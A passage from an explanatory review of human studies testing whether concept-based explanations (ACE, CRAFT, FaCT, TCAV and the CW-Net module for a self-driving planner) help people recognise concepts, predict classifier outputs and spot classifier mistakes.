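The limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to read, which can be much smaller than the vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast it with the vocabularies of Interpretable Basis Decomposition and Network Dissection, but the methods choose concepts from those vocabularies. The explanation of "topiary garden" has only seven concepts, although the "bedroom" formula has 37, which exceeds the limit. Software could also mark the concepts in each photograph. This would save readers the work that caused the mistakes here, but the software would make mistakes of its own.

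### Recognising and naming discovered concepts

ACE and CRAFT leave their concepts unnamed, so researchers have tested whether people can recognise them from pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. On average, participants were right 99% of the time for concepts discovered by ACE and 97% for concepts labelled by people in Broden. When asked whether a set of segments from one concept or a set of random segments from the same class was more meaningful, they chose the concept 95.6% of the time.

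People agreed less when they had to name a concept, although 77% of their answers were one of the two most common words. So people can easily recognise that pictures belong together even when the set has no obvious name.

Fel and colleagues used a harder odd-one-out test for CRAFT, in which all five crops came from the same class and one belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found the odd crop 70.2% of the time and non-experts 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. With sub-concepts from an earlier layer, the scores rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, though only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. CRAFT's lower scores don't show that its concepts are less coherent than ACE's, because crops from one class can look alike and a rectangular crop can contain several things.

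Ratings also measure understanding, but they come closer to measuring liking. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a classifier that bases its predictions on concepts from a sparse autoencoder. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most activated each concept and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable the concept was. The volunteers rated these concepts well above single channels of the network without the autoencoder.

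For each concept, some volunteers saw only the images, while others also saw heat maps of the pixels that activated it. The heat maps helped most with concepts from early layers, raising their ratings by about half a point. One concept, for upward-facing curves, gained 2.5 points, presumably because it is hard to tell from whole photographs that they share a curve. However, the published comparison covers only concepts rated 2.5 or less on average without heat maps. Some of these were rated low by chance, and a second group of people would probably have rated them higher even without heat maps.

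A high rating also doesn't show that people understood a concept correctly or agreed on its meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and examples because concept explanations resemble human reasoning, but in their own study such explanations had no clear advantage in prediction.

None of these picture tests requires participants to know what the classifier does with a concept.

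### Learning to predict new answers

To test whether explanations teach people how a classifier behaves, Fel and colleagues showed participants a small set of images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then asked them to predict its answers for new images. The three tasks used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a classifier of red foxes and kit foxes that fails in complicated ways. The table gives participants' average accuracy over three sessions.

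| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best of six kinds of heat map | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts for the class only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with maps of where concepts appear | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT helped greatly with huskies and wolves, but it was hardly better than the best heat map with leaves. None of the explanations improved accuracy with foxes, where accuracy was lower with concept explanations than without them and close to the 50% that guessing between two kinds of fox would give. This is probably because a few pictures are enough to convey a simple rule such as "snow means wolf", while the fox classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule that a handful of concepts can express.

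In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested how well 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners could predict a classifier's output. For each of 40 images, participants said whether they would call it a zebra and whether they expected an ImageNet classifier to do so. Everyone received basic information about the classifier, including its accuracy and some training images. One group got only this information. Another also got global importance scores for six concepts: "animal", "striped", "savannah", "four legged", "horse shape" and "colour". The rest got the global scores and separate scores for each image.

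Participants predicted the classifier's answers correctly 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with global scores, and 82% with both kinds of explanation. The drop with global scores could be due to chance, but the improvement with both kinds was significant.

This seems to conflict with the husky and wolf result, where concepts for the whole class were enough to raise accuracy from 62% to 85%. This may be because learning about snow changes what people expect of that classifier, whereas nearly everyone already knows that stripes matter for zebras. Schrouff and colleagues also point out that their task concerned individual images, many of them borderline cases, which a general description of the class would be unlikely to settle. The studies also differ in their participants and in how much practice people had with the classifier's answers.

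The image scores may also have helped participants by letting them guess the prediction from the size of the scores, without learning how the classifier works. The scores measure how much each concept contributes to the classifier's output for "zebra" compared with a baseline, such as a blank image, so they tend to be small when that output is low. For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which the classifier didn't call a zebra, all the scores were zero. Some participants wondered whether scores of zero meant that the classifier had rejected "zebra".

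Participants with image scores also agreed more with one another about what the classifier would answer. Their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 for people without explanations and 0.28 for those with global scores only. This could reflect a shared understanding of the classifier or a shared way of reading the scores. Taking the scores away and asking people to predict the classifier's answers for new images, as in the CRAFT study, would help distinguish the two.

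### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Schrouff and colleagues looked separately at images that the classifier got wrong, using the majority opinion of the participants as the correct label. There were only 11 such images. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for them 68% of the time without explanations, 68% with global scores and 74% with both kinds of score. The increase wasn't statistically significant. For images that the classifier got right, the figures were 66%, 66% and 84%. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since the 69% overall accuracy without explanations is higher than the figure for any kind of image.)

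Explanations therefore helped most when the classifier agreed with people, which is when users need them least. But the study used only 11 images, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants also doubted whether the six concepts covered everything that mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted signals measured more directly how well people find errors. People shown TCAV scores rejected a faulty classifier only if they already knew what to look for.

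In the caption experiment by TCAV's developers, participants looked at heat maps for four images at a time, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. In more than half of the conditions, they rated the wrong one higher or saw no significant difference. Whenever one of the two kinds of heat map led people to the right conclusion, the other did not. These results are evidence against those heat maps, but the experiment didn't test whether people can draw the right conclusion from TCAV scores, because participants never saw any.

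In work published in September 2026, researchers from MIT and the company Motional tested CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver on board, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net is a module inside the network that plans the car's path. It translates the network's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the rest of the network must use to choose the path. This makes it more like a concept bottleneck model than TCAV. Because CW-Net describes the current situation instead of ranking concepts for a class, its results may not carry over to rankings for image classifiers.

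The explanations helped the safety driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations. In online simulations based on real drives in Las Vegas, they also significantly improved non-experts' predictions. In one case described by MIT News, the car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. The explanations showed that the planner wasn't properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency brakes came on when it got too close. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier.
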